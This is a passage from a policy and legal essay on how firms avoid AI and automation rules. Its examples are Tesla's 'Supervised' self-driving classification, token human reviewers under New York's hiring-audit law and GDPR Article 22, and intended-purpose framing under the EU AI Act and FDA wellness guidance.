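According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted the findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla would keep both licences. Tesla had already changed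 the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla has since sued to overturn the decision. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV did not show that consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that the features need supervision.

The decision changed Tesla's language but did not bring its cars under the permit rules and, if anything, helped Tesla stay outside them. The DMV's case rested on the finding that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still cannot. That finding makes the names misleading, but it also supports the Level 2 classification, and adding "(Supervised)" makes the product's name more consistent with that classification.

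### "Designed with the goal"

The DMV's new testing rules come closer to Smith's position. The older definition depended on whether a vehicle was capable of driving without monitoring. The new one adds that an autonomous vehicle is "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. That wording was missing from an earlier version, the California DMV's *Potential Draft Regulatory Language*, so the department added it while developing the rules.

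Two other provisions would make the definition easier to enforce. Having a person monitor the car and take over when necessary does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle, which rules out Uber's argument. The DMV may also use any relevant information to determine a system's level, including media reports and other regulators' findings, so it doesn't have to accept the maker's classification.

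There is plenty of such information about Tesla. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the company now aims to offer unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only by adding those cars to its Robotaxi fleet in limited areas. Tesla could answer that the current release is designed for Level 2 and that the unsupervised version will be a different product. The rule does not settle whether "designed" refers to the software in the car today or to the development programme behind it.

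The new text has other weaknesses that would give Tesla a serious argument in court. The definition still begins by requiring that a vehicle *is* capable of operating without a person's control or monitoring. A car developed toward that goal but not yet capable of it satisfies the definition's second sentence but arguably fails the first. The Vehicle Code also still excludes driver assistance, and a department cannot override a statute by regulation.

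If the DMV uses the new wording, it could apply it more easily to Tesla's ride service than to ordinary customers. The rules define testing as operation by a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate or validate the system. Tesla trains and audits the service's drivers, so they resemble Uber's test drivers much more than a customer driving to work does. Tesla would reply that the purpose of the rides is transport. If the rides counted as testing, Tesla could lose a lot of revenue, because a company that is only testing cannot charge fares.

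### Rules that cover Level 2 too

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) avoided much of this problem with Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as automated ones. For Level 2, these include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Staying at Level 2 therefore does not exempt Tesla from the order. Tesla cited the order to the CPUC as a reason California did not need its own reports.

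The federal order is a limited substitute because it collects reports of crashes but not the number of trips or miles, so nobody can calculate a service's crash rate from it alone. The reports also depend on what the maker records. In March 2026 NHTSA moved an investigation of FSD in poor visibility, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to the last stage before it can order a recall. EVXL reports that the agency thought limits in Tesla's internal data might have led to under-reporting of related crashes.

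Public access to crash information is another difficulty. After a Model Y left a Missouri motorway and its driver died, Tesla reported in a filing that driver assistance was on, but parts of the filing were redacted (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*).

Some countries specifically regulate what carmakers can call their systems. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve terms for vehicles that the state has authorised as self-driving. Once a term is reserved, using it to market a Level 2 car to consumers can be an offence without proof that anyone misunderstood it, so the argument Tesla is making in its California lawsuit would not be a defence. In 2025 Chinese regulators told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving".

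Tesla has changed names under pressure in Europe as well as in California. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. In the United States it is still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The revocation stopped Uber's test, but neither of Tesla's name changes altered what the software does or which permits Tesla needs to use it.

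## Adding a human reviewer so that the system only assists

Tesla's California ride service stays outside the permit rules because the state treats the person behind the wheel as the driver. Employers and lenders can make a similar argument by putting a person between the software and the applicant, then saying that the person decides and the software only gives advice. This can matter because some laws cover only decisions that software makes "solely" or that it "substantially" shapes, and lawmakers in California and Colorado have also tied duties to how far a system replaces or influences human judgement.

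The CV company's confirm button is a simple example of this. Suppose its software ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter confirms the top 20 without opening any CVs. Another recruiter reads all 200 CVs and agrees with the ranking. Both leave the same record, with 20 interviews, 180 rejections and a person's name on every decision.

Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on machine output "automation bias". The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. There is also some evidence of this tendency in lending, where a German court found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the credit score is too low.

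A careful reviewer would usually agree with an accurate score, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the system. A more informative test would be to give reviewers some deliberately wrong scores and count how many they catch. Outsiders can't run that test because the firm controls what its reviewers see.

### New York's three-part test

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for differences in outcome by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. These duties fall on the employer,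 not the vendor that built the tool.

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, an employer meets this condition if it does any of three things with a score, ranking or similar output:

- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

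A hiring tool can still fall under New York City's law on automated employment decisions when an interviewer makes the final choice. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states that screening at any stage counts as an employment decision. Searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply does not count, because they haven't applied for a specific job.

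Four hypothetical employers could buy the same CV tool and have different duties:

| Employer | How it uses the score | Does the law apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | Rejects everyone below 60 | Yes, because nothing else matters at that stage |
| Retailer | Weights the score at 40%, an interview at 30% and a written test at 30% | Yes, because the score has the most weight |
| Publisher | Weights all three equally | No |
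| Hospital | Lets a manager choose, but reverses the choice if the score disagrees | Yes, because the score overrules a person |

The retailer could leave the law's scope by copying the publisher's equal weights, but its ranking of candidates might change very little. Suppose Ana gets 90 from the software, 60 for her interview and 70 for her test, while Ben gets 60, 80 and 70. Ana beats Ben by 75 to 69 under the retailer's current weights and by 73 to 70 under equal weights.

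Official weights can also understate a score's influence. If interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 75, and test results are equally close, but the software's scores range from 20 to 95, the software will determine most of the ranking even though it officially counts for a third. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of a study the group helped run, says that if a manager in practice pays most attention to the software's output, it isn't clear how anyone else would find out.

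### How the wording survived

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the city's draft rules from January 2023. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted the condition to stay, and the city kept it.

The researchers also interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, and concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Their evidence has some limits, because some of the researchers had commented on the civil society side and auditors lose business when clients decide the law doesn't apply. But the industry's comments are on the public record, and the auditors were well placed to hear what clients said about the law.

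### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured how many audit reports and notices job seekers could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, there were 14 audits and 12 notices.

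The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of less credentialed workers. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice employers sent only to applicants.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may not have used such software at all, so the replies don't show how many had relied on the "substantially assist" condition. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but this would not exempt them if the tool's output still had the most weight.

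One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That is a real change in conduct, although nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software are less biased.

### Why silence proves nothing

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law applies. An employer whose audit can't be found might use no hiring software, or might give the software's output too little weight to be covered. It might also be breaking the law because it doesn't know the law exists, is using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or has decided to keep a bad result private. Or it may have published the audit somewhere that the students who searched for it didn't look.

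This makes it impossible to calculate a compliance rate. If only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 audits would mean that 90% of them had published one. If 200 did, the figure would be 9%. Whether an employer is covered depends on how it weighs a score internally, and the city keeps no central register of tools or audits.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, even though Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias. Audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, so a published audit could help someone sue. The fine for a single year-long violation of Local Law 144 is at most $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

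Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit providers also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to publish it. Those clients were evading the law, but their careers pages look the same as those of an employer that has lawfully stayed outside it.

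### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

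The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports that the department received only two complaints in two years. This is unsurprising because applicants can rarely see whether software ranked them, let alone how much weight a recruiter gave its score.

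The department agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would let officials see how recruiters use a score. This could help more than better reviews of published audits, which would not solve the scope problem because an employer that considers itself exempt has no audit to review.

In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's report as the main development under the law. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees but does not change the three-part test.

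### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, looks even easier to avoid. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A literal reading of "solely" suggests that a bank could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve each refusal.

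The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights because it considered them trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

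The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. The judges went through three conditions:

1. **Was there a decision?** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its recitals use it broadly enough to include a "measure" that significantly affects someone. The judges concluded that it could cover the calculation of a credit score.
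2. **Was it solely automated?** SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, so this condition was met.
3. **Did it significantly affect the person?** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and the judges accepted that this was enough.

Therefore, when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is already the decision, and nothing a bank employee does afterwards takes the score outside Article 22.

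The judges also said that treating the score as mere preparation would risk "circumventing" Article 22. The agency could say that the bank made the decision, and its scoring would then fall outside the rules even though it largely determined the result. OQ would also be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

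Under the ruling, an agency can still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applies and it provides the required safeguards, though the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law contained a valid authorisation.

The ruling also depends heavily on its facts. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders use the scores. They did not say what would happen if banks refused 60% of low scorers and approved the rest after a proper review. Their point about circumvention concerned three separate parties and applies less directly to an employer that runs its own model, because that employer can explain the score itself.

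### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which the same company ran the software and employed the reviewers. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know why. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that staff on its risk team in Krakow then investigated each case by hand.

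The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, before making a final decision. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

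*Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes from the case that a reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision. Three of the four drivers won access to information but not their jobs back, a more limited outcome than some accounts suggest.

The same court ruled on the ride-hailing company Ola that day. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers had asked about its "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the way it allocated journeys. In the Uber and Ola cases, the judges treated several processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating fraud scores. Their treatment of fraud scores anticipated SCHUFA, since a score can harm a driver before anyone makes a formal decision.

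The drivers did not get their information quickly after winning. In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling and owed €584,000, at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

The Dutch data protection authority has separately fined Uber over suspensions and deactivations between 2018 and 2022. In its reply, included in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It denied the regulator's finding that its computers had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

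### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 in a wider revision of EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, offered a compromise. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note, it would keep the prohibition but make the contract exception easier to use. A firm could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

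The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The April text would leave the SCHUFA reasoning intact, because it changes when automated decisions are lawful without changing the definition of an automated decision. It might reduce the use of token reviewers, since a lender that can lawfully automate a refusal has less reason to present it as a clerk's decision. Applicants would still have a right to ask for human intervention and contest the result.

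### The AI Act's answer

Yew and colleagues predicted that firms would add a human reviewer to a model to escape the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, would prevent firms from avoiding the high-risk category this way. Under paragraph 70, a system with a use listed in Annex III is classified by its intended purpose alone. Human involvement can't change that purpose, so it has "no effect" on the classification.

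The Commission adds that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If adding a reviewer removed a system from the category, providers could avoid the high-risk duties by complying with one of them. Smith made a similar objection to Uber's reading of California's testing rules.

Paragraph 71 gives human involvement a limited role. To get the exemption in Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider must show that its system meets one of four conditions. The way people work with the system can help show that its task is narrow, preparatory or only an improvement to finished human work. But the provider can't get the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement, and a system that profiles people can't be exempt at all. The CV company's software evaluates applicants individually, so the confirm button almost certainly wouldn't help.

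Wright and colleagues recommended much the same approach for New York. They would have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would make coverage much easier to check, but an employer that gives a score very little weight would have the same duties as one that always follows it, and would lose a reason to rely on it less. The Commission's draft is not binding, and courts could read the Act differently.

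### Why "solely" held better than "substantially"

Article 22 should have been easier to escape than New York's law, because "solely" is narrower than "substantially". New York's test is also similar to the one in SCHUFA, since a score that outweighs every other criterion is close to one on which a lender "draws strongly".

The bigger difference is who has to produce the evidence. In New York, an employer decides privately whether the law covers it, using weights it chose, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge the answer. The GDPR gave OQ and the drivers a right to request information, and they could go to court when the companies refused. Uber then had to show what its reviewers actually did, but it couldn't. In SCHUFA, the judges considered what happened to people with low scores, and a company can't change that by calling someone the decision-maker.

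Article 22 has been effective only in disputes that reached a court, and OQ waited more than five years between her complaint and the ruling. Neither SCHUFA nor the Amsterdam cases show how many European firms have decided that their own reviewers are enough to keep their systems outside Article 22.

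## Stating a purpose that the law does not cover

Under the European Commission's draft interpretation of the AI Act, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change it. A provider could instead try stating a different purpose in the brochure, manual and terms of service, without changing the software or its users.

### Why the maker gets the first word

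Many products are harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A kitchen scale and a hospital pharmacy's scale may contain the same sensor, but an error that makes no difference to a cake could poison a patient. Treating every scale as pharmacy equipment would burden bakers needlessly, so product law usually classifies a product by its intended use. The maker states that use first, because a regulator needs the classification before the product goes on sale, when there are no customers to observe. The maker also has to choose a use before it can test the product or write instructions.

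Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider's own documents specify, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The European Commission says in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems that these documents should state unambiguously what the system does and what it is for. National market surveillance authorities supervise the provider's assessment.

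The Act distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that falls outside that purpose but that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant to job seekers, and a recruiter pastes in ten CVs and asks which is best. Even though the company could have predicted this use, it doesn't make the assistant high-risk if it counts as misuse. Providers therefore have a reason to describe high-risk uses as misuse.

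### Two ways out of US device law

US medical-device law also depends on intended use, and one company has openly contested its classification under that law. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't have to accept the maker's stated intent, because its rules let it infer intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

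The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's guidance document *General Wellness* (2026) adds a wider policy for low-risk wellness products, including hardware. The agency doesn't intend to examine whether these products are devices, or to enforce the device rules if they are.

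Another exclusion covers clinical decision support, which is software that advises health professionals. It has to meet all four of the criteria that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

| Criterion | Software that fails it |
| --- | --- |
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | A program that measures a suspected nodule on a scan |
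| It works with medical information about a patient, or with other well-supported medical information | A program that bases a diagnosis on sources nobody can verify |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A program that advises patients directly |
| It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation and not rely mainly on it | A program for emergencies that leave no time for review |

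The last criterion requires more than having a person approve the output. The FDA recommends that developers explain the software's method, data and validation in plain language, and point out missing or unusual inputs. The FDA also treats software differently depending on how far ahead it predicts. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device.

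### Whoop's blood pressure estimates

Whoop sells a wristband that tracks heart rate and sleep. The FDA considered it a wellness product until May 2025, when Whoop introduced Blood Pressure Insights. Users calibrate this feature once with an ordinary cuff, and software then estimates their blood pressure each morning from their heart rate and blood flow during sleep. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings.

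Whoop told FDA officials in two meetings and a letter that its blood pressure feature was for wellness. The officials disagreed, and in July they sent the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), which threatened seizure, an injunction or fines. They argued mainly that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever purpose the maker states. The FDA had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels didn't mention those conditions.

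The FDA also cited the product's design and marketing. Whoop showed each estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range, and its website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights". The company's disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence, and the FDA pointed out that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension anyway. An estimate that was too low could falsely reassure them and delay treatment.

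Whoop replied in a public statement, *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, that the feature helps members understand how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress and exercise. The company said it clearly tells members not to use the estimates for medical decisions, and that the Cures Act excludes such functions. It told the FDA on 4 August that it would keep offering the feature, according to The Boston Globe's *Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool* (2025). It also argued that regulating the feature would contradict the health secretary's policy of "clearing away regulatory barriers".

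Refusals like this are uncommon. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told The Boston Globe that Whoop was "playing with fire". The genetic testing company 23andMe received a similar letter in 2013 and eventually complied. Whoop also knew how to get authorisation, because it had already obtained it for a feature that checks heart rhythm.

The FDA was right not to treat the disclaimers as decisive. If a disclaimer in an app could override a product's obvious function, the device rules would apply only to makers who did not include one. Whoop also weakened its account of its purpose by stating in its own article that the effects of blood pressure on sleep, recovery and performance were "not well understood or widely studied".

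But the "inherently associated" argument is too broad, because it would also cover heart rate. Doctors use heart rate to diagnose illness, yet the FDA lets fitness bands display it without clearance. A healthy athlete might be curious about both heart rate and blood pressure. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that the letter came less than a month after the health secretary told Congress he would like all Americans to use wearables.

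### The FDA moves the line

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision support. A product that estimates blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without piercing the skin may now count as a wellness product if its maker intends the estimates solely for wellness and not as a substitute for an authorised device. The product must also not guide treatment, and any values that look like clinical ones need validation. One of the FDA's examples is a wrist-worn product that tracks sleep, pulse and blood pressure, much as Whoop's does.

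The FDA tightly restricted how makers describe these products. A wearable loses its wellness status if the maker calls it "medical grade" or refers to diagnostic thresholds. It may suggest that a user see a health professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or describe the reading as abnormal. These limits keep the product further from diagnosis, but a user with dangerously high blood pressure could get a vaguer warning than the software could give.

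The change to decision support was smaller. Software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation, rather than several options, still fails the third criterion. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, reported that the FDA wanted to encourage adoption of AI health products. Covington (2026), in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, notes that many existing policies remain and doesn't consider the revision a fundamental deregulatory shift.

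The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* concludes that the FDA clarified the wellness product category and "somewhat" expanded it. The FDA did not ask for public comment on either document. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found this unusual because the changes were more than minor.

In June 2026 the FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the dispute with Whoop. Because Whoop had changed the feature and its labelling, and in line with the new guidance, the agency did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version. The agency didn't say what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether Whoop altered the estimates and the gauge or mainly the words around them.

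Whoop's chief executive, Will Ahmed, said that many experts had advised the company that removing the feature was "the only path forward", according to SGB Media. Whoop kept it available for the 11 months between the two letters, while the FDA rewrote its policy. Whoop did this under a health secretary who supported wearables, so other companies may not be able to copy it. The FDA also never conceded that the feature wasn't a device. The agency's guidance is not binding on it, and no court ruled on the question, so a future administration could return to the 2025 position.

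### Chatbots for stress

The wellness category depends even more on wording for mental-health chatbots. The FDA treats a claim to "manage stress" as a wellness claim and a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder as a medical one. It also accepts a claim that, as part of a healthy lifestyle, software for tracking sleep, work and exercise may "help living well with anxiety".

A company could sell the same chatbot as a way to unwind after work, a habit tracker for people with anxiety, or a treatment for an anxiety disorder. The conversations might be identical, but only the third description is clearly medical.

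The product must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether it is invasive, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. These questions fit physical products better than conversations. Bad advice to a suicidal user could be as dangerous as many devices. The word "intervention" may be broad enough to cover such advice, but none of the examples in the guidance is a chatbot.

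The FDA could still look beyond the company's stated purpose, as it did with Whoop. If the chatbot gave users a standard depression questionnaire and then led them through a course of treatment exercises, its design would suggest a medical purpose. The decision-support exclusion would not apply, because it covers advice to professionals, not patients. But a chatbot's purpose is harder to infer than a gauge's, because the chatbot may discuss a user's workload one day and offer a diagnosis the next.

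Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Because the Act regulates the service, a company can't avoid the ban by showing that its chatbot isn't a medical device. But the Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, so the company's description of its product still matters.

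### A tutor sold as a general assistant

The AI Act creates a similar incentive in education. Annex III covers systems intended to decide who gets into a school, evaluate what students have learned, or detect cheating in tests. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives exam scoring as an example. A tutoring system that only explains algebra is probably not high-risk, but one that marks students' work for a school and uses the marks to choose their next lessons probably is.

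A company that sells the second kind of tutor could call it a general assistant instead. It would advertise the product for writing, planning and research, and let teachers discover that it could also mark essays. Yew and colleagues predicted this kind of move but didn't document a company making it.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines addresses this strategy directly. It applies to systems with several purposes and to general-purpose systems, and works in three steps:

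1. **Look at everything the provider has written.** This includes contracts, terms of service and usage policies as well as instructions, sales material and technical documentation.
2. **Ask whether the provider presents the system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses.** If so, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
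3. **Compare any exclusions with the rest of the material.** A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the banned use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the documents.

Calling the tutor a general assistant could therefore bring it under the Annex III categories for hiring and credit scoring as well as education, whereas a narrow description might have kept it outside every category.

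Paragraph 12 also gives foreseeable use more weight than the distinction between purpose and misuse suggests. This is compatible with the distinction, because a use is misuse only if it falls outside the purpose the provider set. If a company advertises an assistant for any task, a teacher who marks essays with it is not misusing it.

### One chatbot, three sets of documents

Suppose a company has a chatbot that can explain topics, draft text and mark essays. It considers three ways of selling it in the EU, without changing the software:

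| Version | Sales material | Terms and manual | Result under paragraph 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | "One assistant for work, school and home" | No limits on use | High-risk |
| B | The same slogan, with a video of a teacher using it to grade 30 essays | The terms forbid grading students; the manual doesn't mention it | High-risk |
| C | A tool for explaining topics and drafting text | Every document excludes grading, admissions and the other uses in Annex III | Probably not high-risk |

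Version A neither mentions nor excludes grading. The chatbot can grade essays, and the company could easily foresee that teachers would ask it to.

Version B's terms forbid a use that the video promotes. Deleting the video would help, but the company would still be selling a broad assistant and banning that use in only one document.

Version C is the most likely to stay outside the high-risk category. Its documents need to name the excluded uses, because a phrase such as "not for high-risk purposes" would mean little to a teacher who had never read Annex III. The company would also have to keep its sales staff from demonstrating the grading function to schools.

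If a teacher marks essays with version C anyway, that looks like misuse. A school that adopted it for grading could take on the provider's duties, because the Act transfers them to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The school would be responsible for software it hadn't built and might be unable to test. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a change of purpose transfers these duties.

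Whether version C is arbitrage depends on what customers do. If schools stop using the chatbot for grading, students no longer face the risk that put education in Annex III, and the exclusion has worked. But the company might see from its own data that thousands of teachers still use it to mark essays. Paragraph 12 focuses on how the provider presents the system and doesn't address what happens if users routinely ignore clear limits. The FDA, by contrast, used evidence of customers' behaviour against Whoop.

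The company could also program the chatbot to refuse to grade students' work, although paragraph 12 doesn't require this. Doing so would change what the product does as well as its description, and would be much better evidence of the company's intent than the description alone.

### Certainty and unauthorised use

Providers object that they can't tell how much they have to do to exclude a use. The law firm briefing *The EU AI Act* (Slaughter and May, 2026) raises this problem for companies outside the EU, which the Act can cover if people use their systems' output in the EU. In separate guidelines on transparency, the Commission states that unauthorised or unforeseeable use should not by itself trigger the obligations. Yet paragraph 12 suggests that usage terms may not be enough to exclude a use. The firm asks what else a provider could show.

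Slaughter and May expects providers to respond with strict terms, repeated notices to users and, where possible, technical measures that keep outputs out of the EU. Some may delay features or whole products for European customers. The objection is strongest for outputs, since a provider can't track every document or image its customers pass on. It is weaker for marketing, because a company can make its own slogans and videos match its terms.

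Paragraph 12 also may not fit the Act. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, but the European Commission would treat a use as specified if the provider failed to exclude it. This is reasonable for a company that advertises to schools or promises help with any task, but harder to defend for a provider that describes a few ordinary uses and never thought about grading. Providers will also need to update their exclusions, because the Commission can add uses to Annex III.

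These questions may not be settled for some time. The Commission was due to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026, and its consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to Arendt's *AI Act*. In September Slaughter and May still described the guidelines as a draft. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed official developments up to late November, including a draft template for assessing high-risk systems' effects on fundamental rights, but it listed no final guidelines on classification.

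Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. But Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* notes that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach, so a provider that relies on a disclaimer alone would take a considerable risk once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

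## Self-assessment out of the high-risk category

A disclaimer does little to help a provider whose product is designed for a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as filtering job applications. But Article 6(3) allows the provider to accept that its system has a listed use and still declare that it is not high-risk. The provider makes this judgement itself before the product goes on sale, and no authority has to approve it.

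Under *Article 6*, as published online by the European Commission, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system passes this general test if it meets any one of four conditions, unless it profiles people.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system must meet one of these conditions to be exempt, so a provider can't get the exemption by showing that its system is safe for some other reason. A system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains. But the Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the general test, so a system that fits the wording of a condition could still count as high-risk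 if it materially influences decisions.

### How the filter entered the law

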